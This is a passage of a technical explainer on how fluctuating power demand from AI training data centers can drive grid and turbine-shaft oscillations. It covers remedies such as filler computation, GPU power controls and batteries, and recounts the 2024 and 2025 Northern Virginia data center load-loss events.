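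Other modes occur within a single power plant. A large steam turbine has several heavy sections that share one long shaft with the generator's rotor. When demand changes, the electrical force resisting the rotor changes too, while steam keeps driving the turbine sections as before. The shaft twists slightly and then springs back. If demand fluctuates at the shaft's natural frequency, the twisting can build up even if the grid's frequency barely changes. Zhang and Rose cite damage at the Mohave power plant in 1970 as an example, although the oscillation there came from an interaction with capacitors on a transmission line, not from a customer's fluctuating demand.

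The damping ratio, written ζ, describes how quickly a mode dies out once the pushing stops. At a ratio of 3 percent, each cycle is about 17 percent smaller than the one before. If a push of frequency f acts on a mode with natural frequency fₙ, the response is larger than the response to a constant push of the same size by a factor of

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1-(f/f_n)^2\right)^2+\left(2\zeta f/f_n\right)^2}}$$

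When the load fluctuates at the mode's natural frequency, the mode's response is 1/(2ζ) times its static response, where ζ is the damping ratio. This factor is about 17 at 3 percent damping and 5 at 10 percent.

The factor applies to the flow that a constant change in demand would cause through a particular mode, so a 50-megawatt swing at a data center doesn't become an 850-megawatt swing on the grid. If a constant change of 50 megawatts would shift the flow on a distant line by 2 megawatts through that mode, a repeated change of the same size at resonance, with 3 percent damping, would move the flow by about 33 megawatts in each direction. The result depends on where the data center and the line are, since some locations hardly excite a given mode.

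If the data center's load pulses at 10 percent below the natural frequency, the amplification falls from 17 to about 5. The response also builds up gradually, taking about 50 seconds to reach 99 percent of its final size for a 0.5 Hz mode with 3 percent damping. A training job can run for weeks, which is long enough for the response to build up if the rhythm stays steady.

Abrupt changes in demand widen the range of frequencies at which a site can do harm. A load that repeatedly jumps between two levels oscillates at its basic frequency and at multiples of it, called harmonics. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the size of each component. If demand jumps by 100 megawatts and spends equal time at each level, the basic component moves about 64 megawatts to either side of the average,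 the component at three times the frequency about 21, and the one at five times about 13. A job that repeats this pattern every five seconds would push the grid at 0.2, 0.6 and 1 Hz.

Very high harmonics can reach the frequencies of turbine shafts, but they are weak. At 19 Hz, the same 100-megawatt jump once a second would add a swing of only about 3.4 megawatts above and below the average, and less if the change took tens of milliseconds instead of being instant. Krajacic and colleagues also cite work indicating that demand can fluctuate at 5 to 30 Hz during the high-power phase of training, so these faster fluctuations could affect shafts as well as the slow basic rhythm.

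### How large a swing would have to be

The number of megawatts at which fluctuating demand becomes dangerous depends on the frequency of the fluctuations, their location and the grid's damping, and the available simulations model these factors in very different ways.

The most alarming result for a whole region comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, which places seven one-gigawatt data centers on a simplified model of the western US grid with 60.8 gigawatts of demand. At each site, 800 megawatts of the load is steady, and the other 200 megawatts represent AI work that rises and falls at roughly 0.5 to 1.5 Hz. Grid frequency at the worst-affected generator swings by about 0.2 Hz from peak to peak. With half the inertia, the swing exceeds 0.4 Hz, and when the data centers are also three times as large, it reaches about 0.5 Hz. A swing that size centered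 on 60 Hz would take the frequency down to about 59.75 Hz, just above the 59.7 Hz at which ERCOT's first relays disconnect customers.

But the simulated grid was unstable even without data centers. It had growing oscillation modes at 0.852, 1.06 and 1.44 Hz, and operators could not run a real grid in that condition for long. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how large a swing a healthy grid would tolerate. Comparisons between versions of the simulated grid are more useful. When the researchers replaced seven generators with renewable plants, the swings shrank because the change removed the unstable mode near 1 Hz, even though this version had the least inertia. Inertia alone mattered less than whether demand fluctuated at the frequency of a poorly damped mode. Three large sites also caused stronger oscillations than seven smaller ones with the same total demand.

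Krajacic and colleagues find that a sufficiently large cycling load can make oscillations grow without limit in simulations of grids that are stable against small disturbances. The grid may have a steady repeating response to a moderate swing in load, but no such response once the swing passes a critical size. Alternatively, the equations for the network may stop having a solution partway through a cycle, which in practice would probably mean a voltage collapse. The simple amplification formula can't predict either outcome because it assumes that doubling the swing always doubles its effect. These results come from three test systems, so the critical sizes can't be applied to Virginia or Texas.

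When two data centers pulse at the same frequency, their combined effect depends on timing. If their effects on a line are equal, the oscillation doubles when they arrive in step, and is smaller than one site alone would cause only when they are more than a third of a cycle apart. Ko (2026), in *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads*, notes that existing work largely assumes smooth, regular pulses from no more than two sources. The seven-site simulation is an exception, but researchers still know little about what dozens of independent sites would do on one grid.

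The limits needed to protect turbine shafts can be far lower. In *DC-TORQ*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a data center's power demand could fluctuate before the alternating twist on any shaft exceeded a set limit. Several of them work for ISO New England, which supplied data from three real generating units. The team applied these data to ten generators on a standard test grid and limited the twist to 10 percent of each generator's rated torque, an assumed rather than measured value.

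At 22.39 Hz, demand could move by only 1.17 megawatts to either side of its average before one shaft reached the limit. Away from the shafts' natural frequencies, it could move by hundreds or even thousands of megawatts. The limits differ so much because shafts have almost no damping. Damping ratios in this model were between 0.003 and 0.2 percent, and the ratio at 22.39 Hz, 0.167 percent, gives an amplification of about 300.

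Such weak damping also makes the resonance narrow, less than 0.1 Hz wide by the usual measure in this example. The shaft needs about 20 seconds of steady pulsing to approach its full response. Tang and colleagues applied a perfectly regular wave at exactly the worst frequency. A training job whose rounds vary in length by several percent would spread its power over a much wider range of frequencies, so its effect on any one shaft would probably be smaller. An unstable control can hold a steadier frequency than such a job. The Texas oscillation moved power by about 25 megawatts in each direction, slightly more than the 20 megawatts with which Tang and colleagues produced shaft torques some 17 times the limit. Fan and colleagues did not study whether a real shaft near the Texas site had a matching natural frequency.

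Moving the same data center around the test grid also changed the highest torque by a factor of four and a half. The method's results closely matched detailed simulations on this grid, but in a separate test on a single generator, its predicted peak was about 20 percent higher than the simulated one.

ERCOT's engineers estimated a similar scale with a simpler method. In an example by Zhang and Rose, a shaft can withstand an alternating torque equal to 10 percent of the generator's rating, and fluctuations at the generator's terminals are amplified tenfold in the shaft. The terminals can therefore tolerate a continuous fluctuation of 1 percent of the rating, or one megawatt for a 100-megawatt generator. The data center's demand could usually fluctuate by more, because several generators share the fluctuations. But if one site uses up the allowance at a location, any later site there has to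 keep its demand almost flat.

Zhang and Rose acknowledge that the inputs to such a calculation are unreliable in practice, because generator owners could not say exactly how much torque variation was unacceptable and a software change can alter a data center's pattern of demand. ERCOT had proposed a uniform limit of 10 megawatts peak to peak for fluctuations between 0.1 and 55 Hz. In the simulation by Tang and colleagues, that limit would be more than four times too high at the worst frequency and lower than necessary at most others.

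### What grid sensors can miss

ERCOT's instruments initially measured the Texas oscillation at 7.5 Hz, which was incorrect. An engineer relying on that figure would have checked nearby turbine shafts for the wrong natural frequency.

The readings came from phasor measurement units (PMUs), sensors that utilities use to track fast changes on the grid. A PMU estimates the size and timing of the electrical wave and sends only those estimates, in this case 30 times a second. That rate is too slow to correctly represent oscillations faster than 15 Hz, which may instead appear as slower ones. For example, a 22.5 Hz oscillation appears at 7.5 Hz (30 minus 22.5). Recorders that stored 20 samples per cycle of the grid's current later showed that the true frequency was about 23 Hz.

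The PMUs also understated the oscillation's size by at least half, because they contain filters that suppress signals far from 60 Hz. Chatterjee, an engineer at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, puts their reading at 15 to 20 megawatts, compared with 50 megawatts in the detailed recording. Fan and colleagues put the PMU reading at 25 megawatts.

Sending reports more often solves only part of the problem. In one of Chatterjee's simulations, a PMU reporting 60 times a second showed the correct frequency for a 20 Hz oscillation but only a fifth of its true size. The technical standard for PMUs requires accuracy only up to 2 Hz for one class of device and 5 Hz for the other. PMUs are therefore well suited to measuring slow swings between regions, but much less suited to measuring oscillations at the frequencies that endanger shafts.

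Phasor measurement units (PMUs) could miss violations of the new limits on large loads. PSEG Long Island, a utility in New York, restricts fluctuations between 5 and 55 Hz to 3.5 megawatts, based on detailed waveform recordings. Chatterjee simulated oscillations above that size at 1 Hz and 20 Hz. A PMU reporting 120 times a second detected the 1 Hz oscillation but missed the 20 Hz one.

Even a suitable recorder may miss an oscillation that builds up slowly, because many save the full wave only when an event such as a fault triggers them. In Dominion's 2022 case, a recorder at one substation happened to save six minutes around the start of the oscillation. The researchers needed that recording to confirm that the true frequency was 14.7 Hz and not 15.3 Hz, because the two would have looked identical in their other data, which had only 30 measurements per second.

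The 2025 swings, at 0.4 Hz, were slow enough for PMUs to measure well, but a short stretch of data, though accurate, suggested the wrong cause, instability. Mishra and colleagues warn that a standard detector, which looks for a sudden increase in the strength of an oscillation, would probably have made the same mistake. Utilities therefore need long records of ordinary operation as well as fast measurements, but their communication networks cannot easily carry continuous full waveforms from every large site. Chatterjee suggests analyzing the waveforms at each site and sending only the results to the utility.

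## Attempts to smooth the power demand of AI training

Operators of AI training sites can reduce power swings by giving the chips extra work during pauses, limiting how much and how quickly each chip's power draw changes, or storing energy near the servers and releasing it when demand rises. Choukse and colleagues examined all three methods in 2025, using production data and Microsoft's in-house power simulator. They tested the first two on real hardware but only simulated energy storage.

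Their main recording shows a large training job on racks of NVIDIA's H100 chips. *EasyRider*, a paper by Stanford engineers, uses the same recording to test the hardware they built. It reports that the deepest dips came about every 22 seconds, on top of the faster fluctuations at 0.2 to 3 Hz. A remedy therefore has to handle both dips that last a fraction of a second and dips that recur only a few times a minute.

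Drew Baglino's claim about brief peaks above design capacity has some basis at the chip level. A data center GPU may exceed its rated power for about 50 milliseconds, as long as it stays within the rating over a full second. On NVIDIA's newer GB200 system, operators can't set the ceiling for these peaks below 110 percent of the rating. Choukse and colleagues acknowledge that in some designs such peaks may get past the racks' power supplies.

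### Limits a utility might set

Choukse and colleagues describe three kinds of limit, whose values differ between utilities:

- A ramp-rate limit restricts how many megawatts demand may rise or fall per second.
- A dynamic range limit restricts how much demand may vary over short periods. Their example is 10 megawatts for a job that uses 100.
- A frequency limit restricts fluctuations in a critical range, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz. Their example caps these at 20 percent of the total harmonic energy.

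A ramp-rate limit alone is not enough. A site allowed to change its demand by 100 megawatts per second could rise by 100 megawatts in one second, fall by 100 in the next, and keep repeating this, which would push the grid at 0.5 Hz without breaking the rule. The example frequency limit, if read literally, restricts a share rather than an absolute size, so an operator who made every fluctuation ten times smaller would be no closer to meeting it. ERCOT's proposed limit of 10 megawatts peak to peak avoids this problem.

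### A site that swings by 500 megawatts

Suppose a site's demand switches between 1,000 and 500 megawatts every two seconds. Its demand averages 750 megawatts, and the variation disturbs the grid at 0.25 Hz, a frequency at which generators in distant regions can oscillate against each other.

A similar disturbance occurred in January 2019, although a data center did not cause it. An unstable power plant in Florida drove an oscillation with a source of about 200 megawatts, which stopped only when the plant went out of service. Choukse and colleagues say it caused no serious disruption. *EasyRider*, which gives the frequency as 0.25 Hz, attributes the disturbance to an oscillating load and says it damaged generators hundreds of miles away. Because the two accounts conflict on the cause and the harm, the event is better evidence that such an oscillation can spread than that it will cause damage.

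The operator of the example site could hold demand steady at 1,000 megawatts by running extra computation during the dips, or at 750 megawatts by using a battery.

### Filler computation

Filler computation keeps the chips busy with unneeded arithmetic. Meta's engineers added a switch for this to their training software and named it "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup", according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale*.

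Choukse and colleagues built a more elaborate version called Firefly, which monitors each GPU and runs matrix multiplications whenever activity drops below a set level. The main difficulty is timing, because the most reliable power readings from NVIDIA's chips arrive every 100 milliseconds, while a 20 Hz fluctuation repeats every 50 milliseconds. Instead of relying on these readings, Firefly checks GPU activity about once a millisecond, which takes up many CPU cores. It could raise a GPU's power to its full rating, and it slowed the training job by less than 5 percent.

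Even a 5 percent slowdown adds about five days to a 100-day run. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a way to stop the filler sooner when training resumes. Oracle's program repeatedly sends the GPU a tiny task and times it. If the task returns quickly, the chip is idle and the filler can start. If the task has to wait, the chip is busy and the filler stops. The program responds in about 5 milliseconds. Oracle calls the effect on training minimal but gives no figure, and the results it plots come from a synthetic workload.

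Filler is quick to introduce because it needs no new equipment. But a cloud provider often can't run it without the customer's cooperation, and in Firefly's design, a filler crash can also crash the training job on the same chip.

Malik also reports the more common objection, that filler wastes electricity. At the example site, filler adds 500 megawatts half of the time, or 250 megawatts on average, which raises electricity use by a third over training alone. Over a year, the filler uses about 2,190 gigawatt-hours, roughly a third of what Boston consumes, and would cost about $219 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site's peak demand stays at 1,000 megawatts, so the utility doesn't need to provide a larger connection, but power plants have to generate the extra energy and the site has to remove the extra heat.

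Real jobs should waste less power, because they usually pause for less than half of each round. SemiAnalysis estimates the annual cost at tens of millions of dollars for a gigawatt site. An operator can also fill the dips only partway. Raising the low level from 500 to 750 megawatts would halve the swing and add 125 megawatts to average demand.

Choukse and colleagues considered running a lower-priority job in the gaps, so that the power would go to useful work instead of filler. But the computer would have to save and restore that job's state at every interruption, which would delay the smoothing and slow the main job.

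### Power controls on the chip

NVIDIA built a similar function into the GB200. The operator can set how quickly a GPU's power may rise and fall, the minimum power the GPU must draw while a job is running, and how long it must hold that minimum after the work stops. The chip's own power controller enforces these settings, so the function reacts quickly and needs no information about the training software.

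Choukse and colleagues tested a minimum power level of 65 percent of the chips' rating on GB200 hardware, using an artificial load that switched between high and low power. They then simulated a 90 percent minimum using their recording of a real training job, and the job's energy use rose by 10.5 percent. A 900-megawatt minimum at the example site would increase energy use by 27 percent, because that site spends half its time at low power.

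The controls cannot make demand completely flat. The minimum can be set no higher than 90 percent of the rating, and the ceiling for short peaks no lower than 110 percent. A job using 100 megawatts could therefore vary by 20 megawatts, twice the limit in the example. Choukse and colleagues suggest adding filler like Firefly where a utility requires less variation.

The feature also wears out, and the GB200 has a counter to track its remaining life. Choukse and colleagues, some of whom work for NVIDIA, call the expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. Oracle estimates one to two years, depending on use, and concludes that the feature is not a practical long-term solution. Oracle promotes its own software in the same article, but it also has to keep the machines running. The disagreement matters to any utility that relies on these controls when approving a site, since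 a training campus will probably operate for much longer than two years.

### Capacitors in the racks

Storage avoids most of the waste by absorbing energy during pauses and releasing it when the chips resume work. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a rack with 65 joules of capacitor storage per GPU, which fills about half of each power supply. In NVIDIA's measurements on one shelf of power supplies, the capacitors reduced peak power drawn from the grid by 30 percent while a language model was being trained.

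But 65 joules can replace one kilowatt for only 65 milliseconds. If the example site had 500,000 such chips, their capacitors would hold about 9 kilowatt-hours, while flattening its demand takes 250 megawatts for two seconds, or about 139 kilowatt-hours. Sina's *AI尽头是“高质量电力”* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that NVIDIA's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has about six times the storage. On the same assumptions, that would cover less than half of what the site needs.

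NVIDIA's GB300 uses energy storage to cover the shortest dips in power demand and relies on the GPUs themselves to smooth longer changes. A power cap raises demand gradually when a job starts. When the job stops, a "burner" mode deliberately wastes power by keeping the GPUs running, then lets them wind down.

Supercapacitors, which hold more energy than ordinary capacitors, have one clear advantage in that they can charge and discharge extremely often with little wear, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of storage options.

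### Why batteries wear out

The example site needs a battery that stores 139 kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as two electric cars. The difficulty is delivering this energy at 250 megawatts, taking it back over the next two seconds, and repeating the cycle 21,600 times a day.

A 250-megawatt battery with one hour of storage would use less than 0.06 percent of its capacity in each cycle. But over a day it would deliver 3,000 megawatt-hours, equivalent to 12 full discharges. If it lost a tenth of the energy it took in, the loss would average about 14 megawatts, compared with 250 megawatts for filler.

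Such shallow cycles wear a battery much less than deep cycles that deliver the same total energy. *EasyRider* puts a small battery in each rack and models how its cells would age. On a recording from H100 chips, the average current would have emptied a full battery in 20 hours, and the model predicted about 60 years before capacity fell to 80 percent. With harsher swings, the average current would have emptied it in roughly four hours, and the predicted life was about a decade.

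In these two cases, battery life is roughly inversely proportional to the current. If that pattern held, the one-hour battery at the example site would last about three years, and one with only 15 minutes of storage would last about nine months. These are rough extrapolations, and heat could shorten both lifetimes, but they suggest one reason some batteries at AI data centers needed replacement within months. A buyer who considers only the small amount of energy in each cycle may choose a battery that is far too small.

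### Where to put the storage and how to control it

A battery at the site's grid connection can smooth the site's total demand, but the transformers and backup equipment between the battery and the servers are still exposed to the power swings. Storage in the server racks protects this equipment as well as the grid. Choukse and colleagues favor rack storage for this reason, and because a failure there affects only one rack. Central storage would need at least as much total capacity, because the servers' power swings add up when training is synchronized.

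*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of remedies, calls energy storage in racks the most developed device-level option, but warns that adding storage and electronics to a rack creates new ways for it to fail.

The Stanford prototype supplies 10 kilowatts, less than a tenth of what a modern AI rack uses. Its filter of capacitors and coils removes very fast changes in power demand, and its battery handles slower ones. In tests, which included a recording of a small model training on two retired GPUs, the prototype kept changes in grid demand below 10 percent of rated power per second. It used 19 percent less energy than filler, but much of that difference came from the filler's warm-up period, which would be negligible in a job lasting weeks.

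The prototype would not flatten the example site completely. Its battery makes grid demand approach the servers' demand gradually, at a rate set by a control value β of 0.1 per second. If the servers alternate between two levels ΔP apart and spend a time t at each, the remaining swing is

$$\text{remaining swing} = \Delta P \times \tanh\left(\frac{\beta t}{2}\right)$$

For a 500-megawatt swing and two seconds at each level, this gives about 50 megawatts, a tenth of the original swing but still five times ERCOT's proposed limit. Meeting that 10-megawatt limit would require a β of about 0.02, and the battery would have to store more energy to cover each change for longer. The 10 percent ramp limit is also loose for a large site. At 1,000 megawatts, it allows a change of 100 megawatts per second, about nine times as fast as the drop at the 450-megawatt data center in NERC's white paper.

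The parts for the prototype cost about $3,500, or 35 cents per watt. At that price, parts for 1,000 megawatts of racks would cost about $350 million, which is less than the example site would spend on filler in two years. Filler would probably cost less in practice, and installing the batteries would add to their cost, so they could take considerably longer to pay for themselves.

A slow battery can make the swings worse. Suppose the battery at the example site reacts one second late. When the servers jump to 1,000 megawatts, the battery is still charging at 250 megawatts, so the grid must supply 1,250. When the servers drop to 500, the battery is still discharging, so the grid supplies only 250. The delay doubles the swing in grid demand from 500 to 1,000 megawatts. According to *EasyRider*, software that monitors racks can take up to a second to detect a change, so the prototype measures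 the current and responds in hardware. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) still describes high-quality smoothing with large batteries as an open control problem.

Smoothing the start and stop of a job takes much more storage than smoothing its rounds. To spread a 500-megawatt drop evenly over ten minutes, a battery would have to absorb about 42 megawatt-hours, 300 times as much as during one of the two-second dips. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend rack storage for the regular rounds and chip controls or filler for the starts and stops. For still larger sites, they suggest adding big batteries outside the racks.

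### The batteries at Colossus

xAI's Colossus site in Memphis has large batteries, but their effect on the grid is not well documented. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* cites the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, for a figure of 150 megawatts of Tesla Megapacks, container-sized lithium-ion batteries. The site was to receive another 150 megawatts from the grid. The article describes the batteries as backup for outages and periods of high demand.

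In November 2025, xAI announced on its Memphis account that more Megapacks were arriving. Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (2025) links them to xAI's second Memphis facility. The quoted announcement describes them as Tesla batteries designed for utility-scale and commercial storage and does not mention power swings.

The evidence that the batteries smooth demand comes from SemiAnalysis, which describes them as xAI's response to fluctuating training demand, and from Malik's unnamed source on the cracked turbines. The claim is plausible, and 150 megawatts would be more than enough for the changes of 35 to 70 megawatts that NERC's task force reported at the site. The batteries could also smooth demand and still provide backup power, because smoothing uses so little stored energy. But none of these accounts compares the site's demand with and without the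 batteries running, so they don't show how well the batteries work at Colossus.

### The federal test bed

The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly called NREL, is the federal energy laboratory near Denver. It has two relevant installations, though Malik mentions only one test bed there.

NLR opened the Agora test bed in May with funding from the Department of Energy and industry partners (NLR, 2026). *Agora Large-Load Test Bed* describes a 2-megawatt grid simulator that companies can use to test how a data center's equipment and controls respond to different grid conditions before installation. Schneider Electric is among the first users.

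The larger equipment is at NLR's Flatirons Campus. *Data Center Power Systems* (Wallen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes two simulators there, with capacities of about 7 and 20 megawatts. The smaller one can imitate an AI data center while the larger one imitates the grid, with the device under test connected between them. Instruments sample voltage and current 50,000 times a second, fast enough to capture oscillations that ordinary grid sensors miss. Engineers can also imitate a weak grid connection, apply voltage dips, and measure how a device responds at different frequencies to find controls that might become unstable. They then use the measurements to check grid planners' computer models.

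In late 2025, ON.energy, a power equipment maker, brought a new kind of uninterruptible power supply (UPS) there. It sits between the grid and the data center and uses its battery for smoothing as well as backup. McDermott-Murphy (2026), in *Could a New Kind of Power Supply Help Make Data Centers Grid-Friendly?*, reports that the UPS withstood surges from 30 to 100 percent of its capacity in as little as 10 milliseconds. By June, Wallen and colleagues reported that the load's fluctuations did not appear in the power drawn from the simulated grid. When they simulated a sudden crash of the AI job, grid demand fell slowly. They also applied voltage dips based on an ERCOT profile.

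NLR has also tested protection for generators. *Integrating Data Centers and Grid Technologies At Scale* (Baggu, 2026) shows a 1-megawatt battery absorbing the fluctuations of a simulated data center that shared a small system with a gas generator of about 2.5 megawatts. This setup resembles the reported use of batteries at Colossus more closely than the ON.energy test does. Neither trial can show how hundreds of such devices would behave together at a gigawatt site, although the computer models that NLR checks against its hardware may help predict this.

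### What smoothing does for the grid

Most of these remedies reduce the swings that reach the grid, but they protect different equipment on the way.

| Remedy | Swings seen by the grid | Equipment protected on site |
|---|---|---|
| Filler computation | Smaller, at the cost of higher average demand | Everything upstream of the chips |
| Chip power controls | Smaller, but not eliminated | Everything upstream of the chips |
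| Rack capacitors | Smaller for very short dips | Everything upstream of the rack |
| Rack batteries | Smaller for dips lasting seconds | Everything upstream of the rack |
| Battery at the grid connection | Smaller if its controls are fast enough | Little of the internal power network |
| Battery on a site with no grid connection | No effect | The site's own generators |
| Conventional UPS | Little effect on swings lasting seconds | Servers, against grid faults |

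None of these smoothing methods by itself prevents load loss, because load loss starts with a voltage dip outside the site. Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Large Loads*, a report for the grid engineers' association ESIG. Servers need the same power when voltage falls, so the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) has to draw more current. Once the UPS reaches its current limit, it stops taking power from the grid. If the site then starts its backup generators, they usually run for at least 20 to 30 minutes before the site can return to grid power.

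Keeping the chips' power demand perfectly steady does not stop a UPS from disconnecting from the grid during a voltage dip. The chips behind it may continue to compute at full power while their demand on the grid disappears. Filler can make this loss bigger by raising the site's average demand. If the example site disconnected at a random moment, the grid would lose 750 megawatts of demand on average without filler and 1,000 with it. Rack batteries can carry the servers through the dip, but they don't stop a UPS upstream from disconnecting.

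Filler can also make a site's power electronics less stable by keeping server load continuously high. One data center operator told ESIG's task force about a test in which 40 UPS units began to oscillate when the servers ran at high load.

Storage can help with load loss if the equipment facing the grid stays connected during the dip and promptly resumes drawing power afterward. Whether it does depends on its current limits, protection settings and battery, so NLR tests ON.energy's device separately for smoothing and ride-through. A battery at the grid connection could also begin charging when the servers disconnect. At the example site, it could replace up to 250 of the 750 megawatts of lost load if it stayed connected.

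Choukse and colleagues propose a safeguard that could itself cause a load loss. A monitoring system would detect dangerous frequencies in a site's power demand and first slow the computing job. If that failed, it would cut power to some circuits or disconnect parts of the site, in coordination with other controls. This might prevent damage to a turbine shaft, but the grid would then have to absorb the sudden drop in demand.

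## The 2024 and 2025 data center disconnections in Virginia

On the evening of July 10, 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data center load disconnected from the grid in Northern Virginia after a transmission line failed. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, found that the data centers' own protection and controls had moved the load to backup power, and that utility equipment had disconnected none of it. NERC said all of the lost load was data centers but did not say how much of it ran AI.

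### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester, a device that diverts lightning surges to the ground, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and left a permanent short circuit. Relays cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds. The line's controls then tried three times to put it back into service. The first attempt closed the breakers at both ends at once. In the second and third, the breakers closed about five seconds apart, so each of those attempts caused two voltage dips.

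| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration (milliseconds) | Cause | Dips in the past minute, including this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | Arrester failure | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | First reclosing, both ends | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | Second reclosing, one end | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | Second reclosing, other end | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | Third reclosing, one end | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | Third reclosing, other end | 2 |

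During the dips, voltage in the affected area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The six dips together lasted about a third of a second, and the utility's protection worked properly each time.

Most of the lasting loss came with the third dip, when about 1,260 megawatts disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. NERC describes this as the third reclosing attempt, but its table of times shows it was the second attempt at one end of the line.

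No single customer accounted for much of the loss. In *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation, Bauer (2025) counts about 60 load points at 25 to 30 substations. Each load point lost between 2 and 85 megawatts, averaging about 25.

### How close the grid came to trouble

Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to return to 60 Hz. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, which is about 246 kilovolts on a 230-kilovolt line. Operators disconnected capacitor banks in the area to lower the voltage.

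Accounts differ on how serious this was. Reuters' *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025) calls the event a near miss and reports that PJM and Dominion cut the output of power plants to avoid possible cascading outages. NERC concluded that neither frequency nor voltage had risen far enough to threaten reliability. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes a presentation to a state working group in which Dominion took a similar view, describing the disconnection of capacitor banks as a normal response rather than an emergency procedure.

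The measurements fit the calmer accounts. The grid withstood the loss of 1,500 megawatts of data centers, although John Moura, who directs reliability assessment at NERC, told Reuters that it was not designed to. His warning makes more sense as a statement about growth. Mike Bryson, PJM's senior vice president of operations, made the same point more carefully in the Wall Street Journal article *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026). "It didn't cause an emergency, but I would say it caused concern," he said of these losses, and he asked what would happen at 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts.

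### From a voltage dip to hours on backup power

NERC's investigators could easily explain why the data centers had switched to batteries, but were puzzled that the load did not come back when voltage recovered. They learned the reason in a call with the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, and Bauer's slides summarize it as "3 Strikes… You're Out!"

The sequence starts when voltage crosses a threshold set in a data center's UPS. These settings generally derive from the ITIC curve, a computer industry guideline on how far and how long voltage can depart from normal before equipment may stop working. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* cites guidance that grid planners who don't know a site's settings can assume it will switch to backup if voltage stays below 70 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds. All six dips in July 2024 were deeper and longer than that.

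The next step depends on the type of UPS. Most designs use batteries, either in units of 2 to 5 megawatts that serve a whole section of a building or in units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack. The battery takes over during the dip, and the load normally returns to the grid soon after voltage recovers. If every site had worked this way, the grid would have lost demand only briefly at each dip.

A rotary UPS instead uses a spinning flywheel to keep the power flowing and immediately starts a diesel engine, which has to take over before the flywheel runs down. Staff typically have to switch the load back to the grid by hand, so even one dip can keep such a site off the grid for a long time.

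The third mechanism, counting repeated voltage dips, caused most of the loss. According to NERC, sites that use it typically switch their load to backup power after three disturbances in a minute and keep it there until staff reconnect it by hand. *Mitigating Data Center Impact on Grid Stability* (Talukdar, Marti and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold for counting a dip at about 70 to 80 percent of normal voltage. The first three dips in Virginia came within 16 seconds, so a site with these settings would have switched to backup power at the third.

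A site's owner has good reasons to count dips. The batteries can carry the servers only until a generator starts, and several dips in quick succession may mean that the grid supply is about to fail, so starting the generators early leaves more charge in reserve. The site also needs cooling, because it will soon overheat if the servers keep running without it. The manual return presumably lets somebody check that the supply is stable before the site depends on it again. But the controls could not distinguish a failing grid from a utility testing one broken line.

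A small change to either the data centers' counters or the utility's reclosing could have prevented the lockouts. No three of the six dips fell within 15 seconds, so a counter with a 15-second window would never have reached three. If the utility had waited another 45 seconds before its second reclosing attempt and left the later intervals unchanged, a counter at typical settings would have stopped at two. NERC therefore advised utilities to consider data centers when they configure automatic reclosing.

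### Why so many sites left together

The same voltage dips reached all 60 load points at practically the same moment. Where controls were set to disconnect a site after three dips in a minute, the third dip triggered them. If each load point instead had an independent 5 percent chance of disconnecting during a fault, three would disconnect on average, and the grid would lose about 75 megawatts, which its operators would hardly notice. Adding more sites with the same settings makes the loss bigger instead of averaging out the risk.

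Testing one device at a time can miss this problem, so *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (2026) argues that certification has to cover the whole data center, including its effect on the grid.

ESIG's *Large Load Disturbance Events* compares the data center losses to the North American blackout of 2003, when protection settings that made sense for each generator caused many generators to disconnect at once. The comparison is useful only for understanding the mechanism, because the Virginia events did not become a widespread blackout.

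Neighboring data centers responded differently in July 2024. Dominion found that some customers rode through the faults while others disconnected after several reclosing attempts. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes an Ohio site that kept its load on the grid through four dips below 90 percent of normal voltage in a 2025 event, because its controls counted dips differently. Such differences help the grid, but nobody had planned them, and a utility can't rely on them if it doesn't know its customers' settings.

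The amount of load that could disconnect at once depends on how much is concentrated in the same area. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), Dominion gives maximum demand of about 4,250 megawatts for the data centers in its Loudoun County cluster and 2,190 megawatts for those in Prince William County. The 2024 loss was less than a quarter of the sum of these maximums, though the two may not occur at the same time.

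### The second loss, in February 2025

On February 17, 2025, less than six weeks after NERC published its review, a tree struck another 230-kilovolt line. Data centers again moved to backup power, voltage rose at several substations, and operators again disconnected capacitor banks. Dominion puts the drop in demand at 1,800 megawatts, compared with 1,551 in July 2024. PJM gives about 1,500 megawatts for both events.

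There were four dips this time, and most of the load again disconnected after the third. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* gives a clearing time of 5.9 cycles of the grid's current, or about 98 milliseconds, which is 50% longer than the longest dip in July. The loss was also more concentrated. It involved 18 substations, and Blunt and Hiller report that about 40 data centers disconnected. The average loss was about 45 megawatts per data center, nearly twice the average per load point in 2024. As sites grow, fewer need to react in the same way to cause a loss of this size.

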